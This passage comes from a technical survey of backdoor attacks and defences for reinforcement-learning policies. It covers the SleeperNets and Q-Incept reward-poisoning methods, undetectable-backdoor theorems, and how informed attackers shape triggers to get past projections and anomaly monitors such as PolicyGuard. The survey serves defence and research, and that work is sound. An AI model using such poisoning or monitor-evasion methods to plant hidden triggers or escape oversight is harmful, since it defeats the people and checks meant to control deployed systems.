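Full coverage is plausible when a developer uses a few well-chosen features and collects data broadly. It fails if the trigger, such as a foreign patch, has its own feature that is absent from the clean data. Then ξ is zero, and the attacker's triggered records do not raise it, because Zhang and colleagues define coverage by the clean data. If the trigger occurs naturally, but in only one transition out of 10,000, ξ is at most 0.0001, and an attacker who controls 0.01% of the data can make the bound vacuous.

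Flexible models have a more general problem. Ye and colleagues assume that, for any two functions f and f′ in the class,

average of (f − f′)² over the data ≥ C · (largest difference between f and f′)²

Let f be the honest value function, and let f′ differ from f by Δ only at triggered states. If those states make up a share q of the data at one step, the left side is qΔ², so C is at most q. An attacker who shifts every triggered record by Δ causes corruption of ζ = qnΔ. The term ζ/(C · n) is then at least Δ, so the theorem allows the attacker's full error. It therefore cannot rule out a backdoor in a neural network flexible enough to represent one.

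Partial coverage gives no guarantee at states that the good policy never visits, but the penalty for scarce data may still help there. In the tabular setting, the penalty is roughly H · √(ε/ν), where ν is the share of records that contain a given state-action pair. If the attacker supplied every record of a triggered state, ν is at most ε for each action there, so the penalty is at least H, the largest possible return. This cancels any advantage the data gave to the attacker's chosen action, and the policy picks an arbitrary action instead. The same happens at uncorrupted states that are equally rare.

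When a trigger consists of an opponent's legal moves, the Nash gap is more relevant than the average shortfall. In a zero-sum game, a small gap limits the harm an opponent can do by any change of behaviour, including standing still. This guarantee requires data that cover such behaviour, which normal episodes may rarely contain.

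## What attackers can prove

An attacker can arrange training data so that the best possible policy for those data contains a backdoor. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved this in *SleeperNets* for an attacker who has broken into the training machine. After each episode, this attacker can add the trigger to a fraction β of the recorded observations and change the rewards around them, but does not alter the agent's actions or the environment.

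### Optimal policies that obey the trigger

Earlier attacks such as TrojDRL use the same bonus or penalty at every triggered step. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea prove that this approach can fail no matter how large the bonus is. In one of their examples, the agent ignores the trigger because surviving lets it collect more bonuses later. In another, it learns to take a slower route even when the trigger is absent, because a longer episode offers more chances of a bonus. The resulting drop in performance could reveal the attack.

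SleeperNets avoids both problems by adjusting the altered rewards to the agent's estimated future return. In the altered training problem:

- at a triggered observation, a policy's value equals the probability that it takes the attacker's action;
- in every clean state, a policy's value is the same as in the original problem.

The optimal policies for the altered problem are therefore exactly those that always do what the attacker wants when the trigger appears and play optimally when it is absent. These two goals do not conflict, so better training should make the backdoor more reliable.

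The theorem assumes that triggered observations never occur in clean play, that the attacker knows the true values, and that the altered rewards can be any size. It describes the optimum, which a real learner may not reach. It also does not establish how many altered steps an attack needs, because the optimum is the same for any β above zero.

In tests on six tasks, the trained policies took the attacker's action at 100% of triggered observations and kept at least 96.5% of the normal return. These figures are averages over three training runs, using the best of several attack settings. The share of steps the attacker could alter ranged from 0.005% in a Bitcoin-trading simulation to 0.5% in two driving tasks and a robot-car task. In Highway Merge, one of the driving tasks, a version of TrojDRL that does not change the agent's actions succeeded only 57% of the time. A training-time defence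 that performs well against TrojDRL on that task may therefore do so only because the attack is weak.

### Keeping the rewards within their normal range

Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes the large values that SleeperNets relies on. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards from −5 to 6. A check for values outside the range would catch these without false alarms.

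Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) prove in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that attacks of this kind can fail if the rewards must stay in range. Their example resembles the fork of Bharti and colleagues. One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, for a total discounted value of 99 at γ = 0.99, while the attacker's action ends the episode. The attacker can add at most 1 to the value of ending the episode, which is far too little. Forcing the agent to take the attacker's action during training does not help, because doing so does not change the action's value.

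The Q-Incept attack also falsifies the record of which actions the agent took, so the learner credits the attacker's action with good results that another action produced. The paper that introduces Q-Incept proves that this makes the attacker's action optimal at every triggered observation, leaves the optimal clean behaviour unchanged, and keeps all rewards in range. The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the best action in every state, but the actual attack has to estimate it.

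The proof has a small gap, because it leaves out the limit on rewards when comparing actions. With the limit included, the attacker's action is still at least as good as any other, but another action can tie with it. This happens, for example, in a task that gives the maximum reward at every step until the agent fails. An optimal policy could then ignore the trigger. The attack that Rathbun and colleagues tested changes rewards more strongly than the one in the theorem, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

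The table shows average success over five training runs, with both attacks restricted to the normal reward range. The number of altered steps is the most that the stated share allows over the whole run. CAGE-2 is a simulation of defending a computer network.

| Task | Share of steps altered | Number of steps | Q-Incept success | SleeperNets success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 15,000 | 100% | 100% |
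| Safety Car | 0.1% | 3,000 | 100% | 87.0% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 45,000 | 100% | 55.6% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 120,000 | 100% | 11.3% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 30,000 | 100% | 0% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 50,000 | 93.2% | 0.1% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 10,000 | 61.6% | 1.5% |

Clipping rewards is therefore worth doing, but it gives no protection against SleeperNets in Breakout, where the player can often stand still for several steps without losing anything. Q-Incept's lower success in Highway Merge is not a reliable sign of safety either, because training there lasts only 100,000 steps, which gives the attacker little time to learn which actions are good. When the attacker used estimates from a fully trained network, success rose to 93.4%.

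### The attacks and the certified budgets

The certificates of Wu and colleagues (COPA) and of Liu and colleagues apply to offline training on a fixed dataset. The SleeperNets and Q-Incept attacks work during live training, where altering a step can also change the data that the agent collects later. Neither certificate strictly covers these attacks, but comparing the numbers still shows how far apart the attacks and the certified defences are.

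In Q\*bert, Q-Incept succeeded 98.3% of the time when it altered 0.03% of the steps, and 21.1% of the time when it altered a third as many. The 0.03% amounts to 4,500 steps, far more than the roughly 700 transitions that Liu and colleagues' method can tolerate in Freeway, although those 700 are a slightly larger share of the total (0.035%).

The trajectory budgets are about 70 for Liu and colleagues in Freeway and at most 25 for COPA with 50 parts. Both attacks exceed these budgets at the rates in the table because they spread the altered steps across training. An attacker who packed the 45,000 altered steps of the Q\*bert test into whole episodes of 2,000 steps would need only 23 episodes, but Rathbun and colleagues did not test whether such an attack would work.

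SleeperNets comes closest to a certified budget when the attacker stops altering data whenever its success rate reaches 100%. In Breakout, this reduced the poisoning rate to 0.001%. If that is the average over a run of 15 million steps, the length used in the Q-Incept tests, the attacker altered about 150 steps, whereas Liu and colleagues' method should tolerate roughly 750 altered transitions in the same game.

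This would not contradict their certificate, because the attack succeeded against ordinary training. Liu and colleagues add noise so that a few records cannot determine the result, and COPA never trains one policy on all the data. The attackers' theorems are about the exact optimum for the whole dataset, which neither method seeks. An attacker who alters a fixed share of the data also alters more steps as training continues, and so eventually exceeds any fixed budget.

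Whether the projection of Bharti and colleagues works against a trigger depends on the trigger's direction, not on the number of altered steps. Uddin and colleagues note that how the attacker planted the backdoor also makes no difference. The attackers' theorems require only that triggered observations never occur in clean play, so they also cover triggers that the projection lets through.

In Q\*bert, the projection reduced Q-Incept's success rate to 18% while keeping the return high. But no setting of the projection worked against a trigger that Rathbun and colleagues had designed with it in mind.

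The image triggers, black-and-white checkerboards of 6 by 6 pixels, are also too large for smoothing to certify.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. The bank can test the classifier as much as it likes before using it.

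A backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. A *black-box* test can only submit inputs and see the answers, while a *white-box* test can also examine the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a result for each:

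| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier, however the firm trained it | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| What the tester has | Answers to any inputs the tester chooses | The architecture, weights and training data |
| Unproven assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert | Certain problems about lattices or random graphs are hard |
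| After someone sees triggered inputs | They still cannot trigger a new input | One example is enough to trigger any input |
| Fine-tuning | The firm can make it ineffective | Its effect is an open question |

In a stronger form of the black-box result, even a tester who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The tester might still notice the part of the network that implements the backdoor, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide.

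In the white-box result, the firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the firm ran the right program would therefore reassure the bank only if it also covered the source of randomness. The result does not extend to deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, so it leaves open whether inspecting their weights can reveal a backdoor.

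For the random-feature networks, the white-box result also limits how well a verifier can check a finished model. An efficient verifier that never approves a backdoored network must also reject nearly all honest ones, because otherwise its approvals would distinguish the two.

Fine-tuning is not a general defence against backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one that has an extra layer, gives the same answers and does not change under gradient descent, whatever the training objective. However, such a network would look suspicious to a user who tried to fine-tune it, because its weights would never change.

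### Catching the trigger as it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still recognise a trigger when it appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function from a known class.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
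3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer at the trigger but may disagree with the honest function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger could swap their roles, so that the backdoor removed an unusual behaviour instead of adding one. The defender could then do no better than guess at random.

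With unlimited computing time, the best defender's chance of error is proportional to dε, capped at one half. Here d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A class with a large d can represent many exceptions, so the attacker has more places to hide one.

The proof uses a defence based on a vote, as in COPA, but the training labels come from the suspect function. The defender trains many new models, each on a small random sample of the function's answers, and raises an alarm if most of them disagree with the function about the current input. For d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each model would learn from 200,000 inputs, and at least 80% of the samples would contain no altered answers. With a thousand models, the defender would raise a false alarm on at most 1% of ordinary inputs and miss fewer than 3% of triggers.

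Neural networks are much harder to defend in this way, because their VC dimension is typically at least as large as their number of weights. For d = 1,000,000, the same error rates would require ε to be one in a billion and each model to learn from 200 million inputs.

Computing time also limits what a defender can do. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples also has an efficient defender. In a model where programs can consult a shared random function, some classes have an efficient defender but no efficient learning algorithm.

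Decision trees show how this can happen. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that a tree reaches after 30 yes-or-no questions handles about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any leaf that deep. But if a backdoor changes very few answers besides the trigger's, the trigger has to reach a deep leaf in either the honest tree or the backdoored one. A randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the honest tree, so it probably reaches one in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore reject inputs that reach very deep leaves, without learning anything.

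*Boolean circuits*, which are networks of simple logical operations, are at the other extreme. If secure program scrambling and hard-to-invert functions exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss against general circuits of polynomial size. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether this is also true of shallow circuits. A policy network with a few layers can generally be written as a shallow circuit, so their impossibility result probably does not settle the question for such policies.

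### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes mitigate or remove even an undetectable backdoor. The methods need only the model's answers, not its weights. Whether they work depends on the correct labels, which the attacker does not control.

A defender can use *random self-reducibility*, a property that lets someone compute the answer for one input from the answers for random inputs. Suppose the correct function f is linear on numbers that wrap around like a clock. To find f(x), the defender picks a random r, queries the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query is random on its own, so the model never receives x or any trigger it contains. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Taking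 the majority of three independent attempts reduces this to at most about 0.12%.

Christiano and colleagues report that the 2024 paper gives efficient methods for correcting individual answers when the correct function is almost linear or almost polynomial. The paper also gives a method for producing an entire clean model for *Fourier-heavy* functions, which are defined by how they break down into simple periodic patterns.

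### From classifiers to policies

A deterministic policy with finitely many actions is a classifier at each step, because it assigns an action to every observation. Conversely, any classification task can be turned into a one-step environment with a reward of 1 for the correct label. A method that could efficiently detect every backdoored policy could therefore efficiently detect every backdoored classifier, which the 2022 theorems rule out under their assumptions.

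Longer episodes do not help the tester. Suppose someone runs the honest and backdoored policies in the same simulator with the same random numbers. If the two episodes differ, they first diverge where the policies choose different actions for the same observation. That observation is an input on which the policies disagree, and by the black-box theorem no efficient procedure can find one without the key. So if the simulator is efficient, no feasible number of test episodes will expose the backdoor, even if the tester searches for triggers.

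The white-box result holds for any method of training the output layer on the random features. It should therefore extend to policies of this form that choose between two actions, but not to the deep policies in the Atari experiments.

The defences are harder to transfer. Christiano and colleagues draw the trigger from the distribution of ordinary inputs, but most triggers in policy attacks never occur in clean play. New models trained on clean observations could respond wrongly to such a trigger, and their disagreement with the suspect policy would then mean little. False alarms also accumulate over an episode, so a rate of 1% per step would produce about 10 in a 1,000-step game.

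Removal needs structure that many policies lack. There is no reason to think that the best action in Breakout is an almost linear function of the pixels, and where several actions are equally good, there may be no single correct label to recover. Removal might work in *linear-quadratic control*, a standard problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, because the best action there is a linear function of the state. But the untrusted controller would also have to give the best action for most of the random states in the queries, which may be very different from the states in ordinary operation.

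Correcting most actions may not be enough. By the performance-difference lemma, a policy that takes a wrong action in a fraction e of the states that the optimal policy visits can fall short of the optimal return by up to e/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1%, the shortfall can be 10 out of a possible 100.

### Why projection and voting can still work

Undetectability limits methods that try to decide whether a policy has a backdoor. Projection removes a trigger in the discarded directions whatever the policy's weights contain, so it doesn't need to detect the backdoor. In the same paper as their undetectability results, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a form of randomized smoothing neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise.

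An attacker with an undetectable backdoor can still choose a trigger that the defence lets through. In the loan example, the trigger could be a small change to the requested amount. Honest applications vary a lot in that amount, so a projection that preserves useful information would keep the change. Rounding every amount to the nearest hundred could remove the trigger without detecting anything, but the bank would have to guess which part of the application the attacker uses.

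Voting also works without identifying the corrupted policies, as long as the other policies outvote them. It would not help against the firm in the loan example, which could put the same backdoor in every policy it sold.

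## Defences without proofs, and how the proved ones compare

Most published defences against backdoored policies have no proven limit on the harm a trigger can do. The evidence for them comes from tests on particular attacks. Some repair the policy's weights. Others leave the weights unchanged and monitor the network's internal signals, the likely consequences of an action, or the actions themselves.

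### Reconstructing the trigger and retraining

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, search for a trigger by training an opponent to make the suspect policy fail. They study the two-player contests in which Wang and colleagues hid backdoors that respond to an opponent's movements. Each round of the search has two phases:

1. The searching opponent moves for 10 steps against humanoid bodies, or 40 against four-legged "ants", and earns a reward whenever the suspect policy loses one.
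2. The opponent then does nothing for 50 steps. If the humanoid falls over, or the ant earns far less than usual, the opponent gets a large bonus. Otherwise it gets a large penalty.

The waiting period is necessary because a triggered policy takes many steps to fail, and its first few actions look much like normal play. Success also depends on the starting position, so Guo and colleagues repeat the search from many random starts. They tested 50 backdoored and 50 normal agents for each type of agent and contest. Within 2,000 rounds, the search succeeded from at least 11.6% of starts for ants and 36.6% for humanoids, and it never found a trigger in a normal agent. With an 11.6% success rate per start, 38 independent starts give a 99% chance of at least one success.

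To repair the policy, the defender takes the episodes that the discovered triggers ruined, finds better actions through further play, and trains the policy to imitate both the corrected episodes and normal ones. This raised the win rate by at least 3% more than Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning. On one graphics card, the search usually took about two and a half hours and the repair about two hours.

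Two later methods also reconstruct triggers and retrain, but they cover image patches as well as opponents' movements. According to *Plan2Cleanse*, BIRD (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) removes neurons sensitive to the backdoor. BIRD also needs the policy's *value network*, a second network that estimates future returns during training. A supplier need not provide this network, because the policy runs without it.

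SHINE (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) works in an environment where the attacker may be active. It identifies the trigger from recorded episodes and retrains the policy to ignore it. Its theoretical claim is that retraining improves the policy's performance when the trigger is present and changes its clean performance by a bounded amount. Guaranteeing an improvement is weaker than limiting the damage, since an improved policy can still perform badly.

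The evidence on SHINE conflicts. Yu and colleagues measured excellent results with it, but *Plan2Cleanse* reports failing to reproduce the published performance, even with the official code and after correspondence with SHINE's first author.

### Reading the network's activations

Vyas and colleagues look for the trigger in the policy network's activations. Even if a trigger looks ordinary on the screen, the policy must process it differently from a normal scene in order to respond to it. They trained a backdoored agent in LavaWorld, the grid where a cross of lava squares makes the agent walk into the lava. They recorded the activations of 256 neurons in 1,000 episodes with the goal in view and 1,000 with the trigger. The two sets differed significantly, although some difference is expected between any two different scenes.

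The detector has to learn from clean episodes only, because the user has no examples of the trigger. Vyas and colleagues trained nine simple classifiers on the activations of 64 neurons in 10,000 clean episodes. The classifiers found up to 92% of the episodes that contained the trigger, with 3% false alarms. After an alarm, a car could hand control to its driver.

These figures are less reassuring if triggers are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, 1,000 episodes produce about 30 false alarms and one true one. A user without triggered episodes may also fall short of the "up to" figures, because they cannot tell which of the nine classifiers works best. The defender needs the policy's weights and a clean environment, but does not have to retrain anything.

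### Planning ahead

*Plan2Cleanse* replaces PolicyCleanse's trained opponent with a tree search in a simulator. The search tries sequences of opponent actions and scores each by how much reward the suspect policy loses. With a set probability, it picks the next action at random from all the opponent's possible actions; otherwise, it picks one near the most damaging action found so far. The method needs no access to the policy's weights, but the simulator must be able to continue from any chosen state.

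The table shows the share of 500 random starts from which each search found a trigger within 1,000 episodes. The last three rows are for a simulated radio network, with backdoors that respond to the trigger almost always, sometimes or rarely.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | *Plan2Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Radio, responsive backdoor | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
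| Radio, moderately responsive | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Radio, rarely responsive | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

In the ant race, random movements worked as well as PolicyCleanse, so success there is weak evidence that a search method is effective. The last row is more informative because an attacker trying to avoid detection would prefer a backdoor that seldom responds during testing.

During deployment, the defence compares the opponent's actions with the triggers it has found. If they are close enough to a trigger, it simulates several alternatives to the policy's next action over a few steps and takes the one with the highest return. In the humanoid race, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the 47.0% of a policy without a backdoor. Part of the gain must therefore come from the planning, which can also improve an ordinary policy. In the ant race, retraining with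 PolicyCleanse gave a higher win rate than this defence, 40.3% compared with 31.3%.

For Atari games, the defence divides the screen into 49 cells and paints over one at a time. If only one of the 49 cells changes the policy's action when painted over, that cell gets a vote. In four tests with different patch designs, the trigger's location received 70% to 94% of the votes. The method can only collect these votes from frames that contain the trigger, so the defender must already be operating where the attacker is active.

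Correcting an action takes about 2,000 simulated steps in the humanoid race and 600 to 1,000 in Atari. In the simpler radio task, it takes about 50 steps, or 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for that system.

### Watching the actions

BehaviorGuard, the defence of Yu and colleagues, monitors the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions. The defender first runs clean episodes and records the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of each action's probability pₖ. At every later step, the drift score is

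½ · Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

Suppose three actions have mean probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. The average clean score is 1.5. If a trigger changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is 116.5.

The guard activates when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean scores at five consecutive steps. It then replaces a random half of the policy's actions with reference actions. For single agents, the reference is the most common clean action at the same point in the episode, regardless of the current state. This is a crude substitute in a game like Breakout, where the right move depends on the ball's position.

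Yu and colleagues also report that backdoored policies have unusual scores even without the trigger. But they show this by comparing them with clean policies, and the user of a downloaded policy has no clean version. The formula also requires a finite list of actions. Yu and colleagues list the extension to continuous actions as future work, yet they report results for simulated bodies with continuous movements.

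*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) requires only the observations and the actions taken. It uses 20,000 clean episodes to train a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction, to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions. The uncertainty serves as the alarm score, and it is high for combinations of state and action unlike those in the clean episodes.

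The model takes a complete episode as input, but an alarm is useful only while the episode is still running. Guo and Huang therefore append the endings of stored clean episodes to the steps so far, compute the uncertainty of the current step for each combination, and average the middle half of the results. The best accuracy required at least 64 endings.

On seven games, the alarm score had an average AUROC of about 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. Guo and Huang evaluated only the first four steps after the trigger, because their backdoored agents failed only after at least seven bad actions in Atari and ten in the contests. Against Q-Incept, the attack that keeps rewards in their normal range, the alarm caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout. It also went off on about 10% of clean steps, which is around 100 false alarms in a 1,000-step game. The method detects triggers but does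 not choose a safer action.

Guo and Huang offer a theorem that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty than clean ones. It assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the model's reference points, which is most of what a user would want proved. The proof also has a gap, because being farther from every reference point does not guarantee higher uncertainty. For example, if two reference points have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, a clean step with a similarity of 0.9 to both has an uncertainty of 0.147, while a triggered step with similarities of 0.85 and 0.6 has only 0.134 (both figures leave out a correction term). The theorem therefore adds little to the evidence from PolicyGuard's test results.

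### What the defender must have

| Defence | Access to the policy | Other requirements | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse | Ability to run it; weights for the repair | An environment with rewards | About 4.5 hours |
| BIRD | Weights and value network | Clean data | 1.3 hours for Atari |
| SHINE | Weights | Complete episodes | 6.75 hours for Atari |
| Activation classifier | Weights | 10,000 clean episodes | Light enough to run during play |
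| *Plan2Cleanse* | Ability to run it | A simulator that can continue from any state | 50 to 2,000 simulated steps per corrected action |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities | 1,000 clean episodes | 19 minutes to prepare |
| PolicyGuard | Observations and actions | 20,000 clean episodes | Slightly faster than SHINE at each step |

The projection of Bharti and colleagues needs only clean observations and the ability to change the policy's input, so its requirements are closest to those of BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard. Sources disagree about what SHINE requires. *Plan2Cleanse* lists it as needing no clean data, while Guo and Huang count it among the methods that assume a clean environment.

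### The projection against its rivals

Two of these papers compare the projection with other defences on the same policies, and they rank it very differently. Yu and colleagues averaged scores over 1,000 episodes, with a small patch as the trigger:

| Defence | Breakout, clean | Breakout, triggered | Space Invaders, clean | Space Invaders, triggered | Seaquest, clean | Seaquest, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
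| None | 445.3 | 33.1 | 722.2 | 114.1 | 1,662.8 | 141.2 |
| Projection | 212.2 | 220.7 | 281.8 | 428.9 | 901.5 | 825.1 |
| BIRD | 478.2 | 404.0 | 626.3 | 653.2 | 1,684.1 | 1,630.8 |
| SHINE | 505.5 | 570.9 | 880.1 | 951.5 | – | – |
| BehaviorGuard | 465.2 | 517.8 | 775.1 | 783.2 | 1,672.8 | 1,656.1 |

The projection is far behind the other three defences here, but the comparison was probably unfair to it. If Yu and colleagues prepared the methods for these scores as they did for their timing test, the projection had only 10 episodes, while SHINE had 10,000 and BIRD and BehaviorGuard had 1,000 each.

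The scores also cast doubt on whether the trigger met the theorem's main assumption. If the projection removed the trigger completely, the sanitized policy should have the same average score with and without it. The two averages are nearly equal in Breakout, but in Space Invaders the policy scored 50% higher with the trigger, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain over 1,000 episodes. Part of the patch may have survived the projection because it overlapped with pixels that change in clean play, such as a score display.

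Some other scores are also surprising. For example, BehaviorGuard scored 517.8 in triggered Breakout, well above the undefended policy's 445.3 in clean play. Yu and colleagues attribute such results to a regularizing effect, but it is unclear why substituting actions from a fixed schedule would improve a policy that already plays well.

*Plan2Cleanse* reports the other comparison. In Pong, each episode ends after one point, which counts as 1 if won and −1 if lost.

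| Defence | Pong, clean | Pong, triggered | Breakout, clean | Breakout, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.033 | 22.93 | 16.25 |
| Projection | 0.973 | 0.973 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| BIRD | 0.960 | 0.960 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | 1.000 | 0.950 | 22.93 | 20.50 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.867 | −0.037 | 8.22 | 6.45 |

Neural Cleanse is a trigger-reconstruction method for image classifiers. The projection has the best triggered score in both games, but its lead over the planning defence is within the reported spread in Pong and only slightly exceeds the spread in Breakout. This comparison fits the projection's assumptions much better. The trigger is a fixed 3-by-3 square, and the projection had 12,000 clean steps. BIRD used about 30,000 steps in Pong and 50,000 in Breakout, a much smaller imbalance than in Yu and colleagues' timing test. Breakout episodes also stopped after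 550 steps, so the wall stayed fairly intact and clean observations varied less than in a full game.

The projection's scores are identical with and without the trigger, as the proof predicts when the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. But BIRD's scores are identical too, though BIRD doesn't guarantee this. The team may have measured both defences in only one condition and copied the scores to the other. If so, the match is not evidence for the theorem.

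Neither comparison tests the projection on a trigger that an attacker chose to survive it. Vyas and colleagues ran that test with the missing tile in Breakout, and the projection failed, but they tested their own classifier in LavaWorld. Nobody has shown that the classifier detects the missing tile or that the projection fails on the lava cross. Uddin and colleagues ran both their autoencoder and the projection on the same difficult triggers, and the autoencoder did far better against three of the four attacks.

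Guo and Huang left the projection out as not applicable, presumably because it cleans observations and does not label individual steps. None of these papers compares its method with the certified training methods of Wu and colleagues or Liu and colleagues. Such a comparison would require the training data, which the user of a downloaded policy does not have.

### Attackers who know the defence

Guo and Huang provide the most detailed test of an informed attacker, one who knows the Gaussian process and designs the backdoor around it. The attacker adds noise to the policy's normal actions, rather than teaching it to fail outright, and adjusts the noise until the uncertainty is as low as in clean play. In two contests, the policy did not learn the backdoor when up to 40% of the training data was poisoned. Above 40%, the backdoor began to work, but the policy also played worse without the trigger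 and the uncertainty rose well above its clean level.

This is encouraging, but it covers only one way of evading the detector. Adding noise to good actions is an inefficient way to do harm. A more capable attacker could look for actions that are common in clean play but harmful at a particular moment, such as standing still in Breakout as the ball comes down.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyCleanse is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but argue that such attacks are impractical because adapting makes the backdoor weaker and easier to notice. The rarely responsive backdoors in the radio tests are a partial counterexample. PolicyCleanse's success rate on them was only 12.1%, even though they were not designed to defeat it.

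Yu and colleagues leave attackers who minimise drift to future work. Their guard acts only after five unusual steps in a row, and a backdoor might do its harm in fewer. *Plan2Cleanse* includes no informed attacker either. It acknowledges that its search can miss rare triggers. Its look-ahead of a few steps in the contests could also overlook damage that develops more slowly.

Informed attackers can also defeat the projection, as Rathbun and colleagues did with a purpose-built trigger, but it was already clear from the theorem which triggers would get through. The weaknesses of the other defences have to be found by attacking them.

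### Wider coverage or lasting protection

The best argument for the empirical defences is the range of attacks they handle. Yu and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance each method recovered, where 1 means a return to the clean level:

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Rewards kept within their normal range | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
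| A patch that moves through four corners | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Sequences of actions in a cooperating team | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

No certified defence covers all four rows. BehaviorGuard also restored win rates in three contests where the opponent's movements are the trigger. In the race between ants, it raised the win rate under attack from 18.8% to 49.7%, compared with 49.9% without an attack. The projection's theorem does not apply to such triggers.

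The other advantage is performance in clean play. BehaviorGuard's clean scores were no lower than the undefended policy's in any of the Atari games, and the planning defence normally leaves the policy alone until it detects a trigger. By contrast, the projection changes every observation, and both voting and training with noise lowered the clean return in Breakout.

The case for proofs is strongest where a small change in the attack defeats a defence that had tested well. In one experiment, Guo and Huang kept the same kinds of trigger but replaced the single network trained to behave in two ways with an ordinary "if" statement that switches to a separate, harmful policy when the exact trigger appears. The AUROC of STRIP, a classifier defence that blends inputs and checks whether the answer changes, fell from 0.90 to 0.48, and that of PolicyCleanse from 0.72 to 0.50, the level of guessing.

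Guo and Huang attribute this to the backdoor no longer being in the learned weights. For PolicyCleanse, a better explanation may be that a trained backdoor also responds to approximate triggers, which guide the search, while an "if" statement responds only to an exact match. PolicyGuard and SHINE kept their accuracy in this test, but nobody could have known beforehand which methods would.

The outcome would have been predictable with the projection, because if a trigger lies in the discarded directions, it makes no difference whether the backdoor is in the weights or in an "if" statement. BIRD, in the table above, is a similar example. It appeared before the attacks that keep rewards in range, and its recovery against them is 0.64 instead of 0.88. A valid certificate still holds against a new attack unless the attack breaks one of its assumptions.

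The full bound of Bharti and colleagues is vacuous at the sample sizes they used, so their proof covers only those future attacks whose triggers the projection removes exactly. An attacker can still choose a different trigger.

A user could combine the two approaches by placing the projection in front of the policy and a monitor such as PolicyGuard behind it. If the monitor also receives only projected observations, a trigger in the discarded directions affects neither the policy nor the monitor, so the exact argument applies to the whole system. Triggers that survive the projection would still have to evade the monitor. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. The user would also have to calibrate the monitor on the projected policy, whose clean behaviour may differ from the original's.

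## What it takes to use a certificate on a real training pipeline

A certificate's guarantee depends on the assumptions in its proof, so a developer or buyer who wants to rely on it has to find someone who can vouch for those assumptions. The people who would know, such as suppliers and data collectors, are often the ones the certificate is supposed to protect against.

### Who could vouch for the assumptions

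The projection of Bharti and colleagues must learn from clean observations. Uddin and colleagues suggest running their radio controller in a controlled test cell before it goes live. The cell's operator could then vouch that the data are clean, if nobody else can reach the controller's inputs. But the cell may not resemble a busy network, and the projection would remove ordinary traffic patterns that did not occur in the cell. Calibrating on live data avoids this problem, but the defence failed against one attack when 10% of the readings in such data contained the trigger.

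Developers can vouch for the training code they wrote, but most pipelines consist largely of software libraries, simulators and rented computers that come from others. Vyas and colleagues planted a backdoor through a library. Rathbun and colleagues planted one through a simulator, and they point out that some earlier attacks needed malware with access to the training machine's memory. A malicious simulator doesn't require a break-in, because the user installs it.

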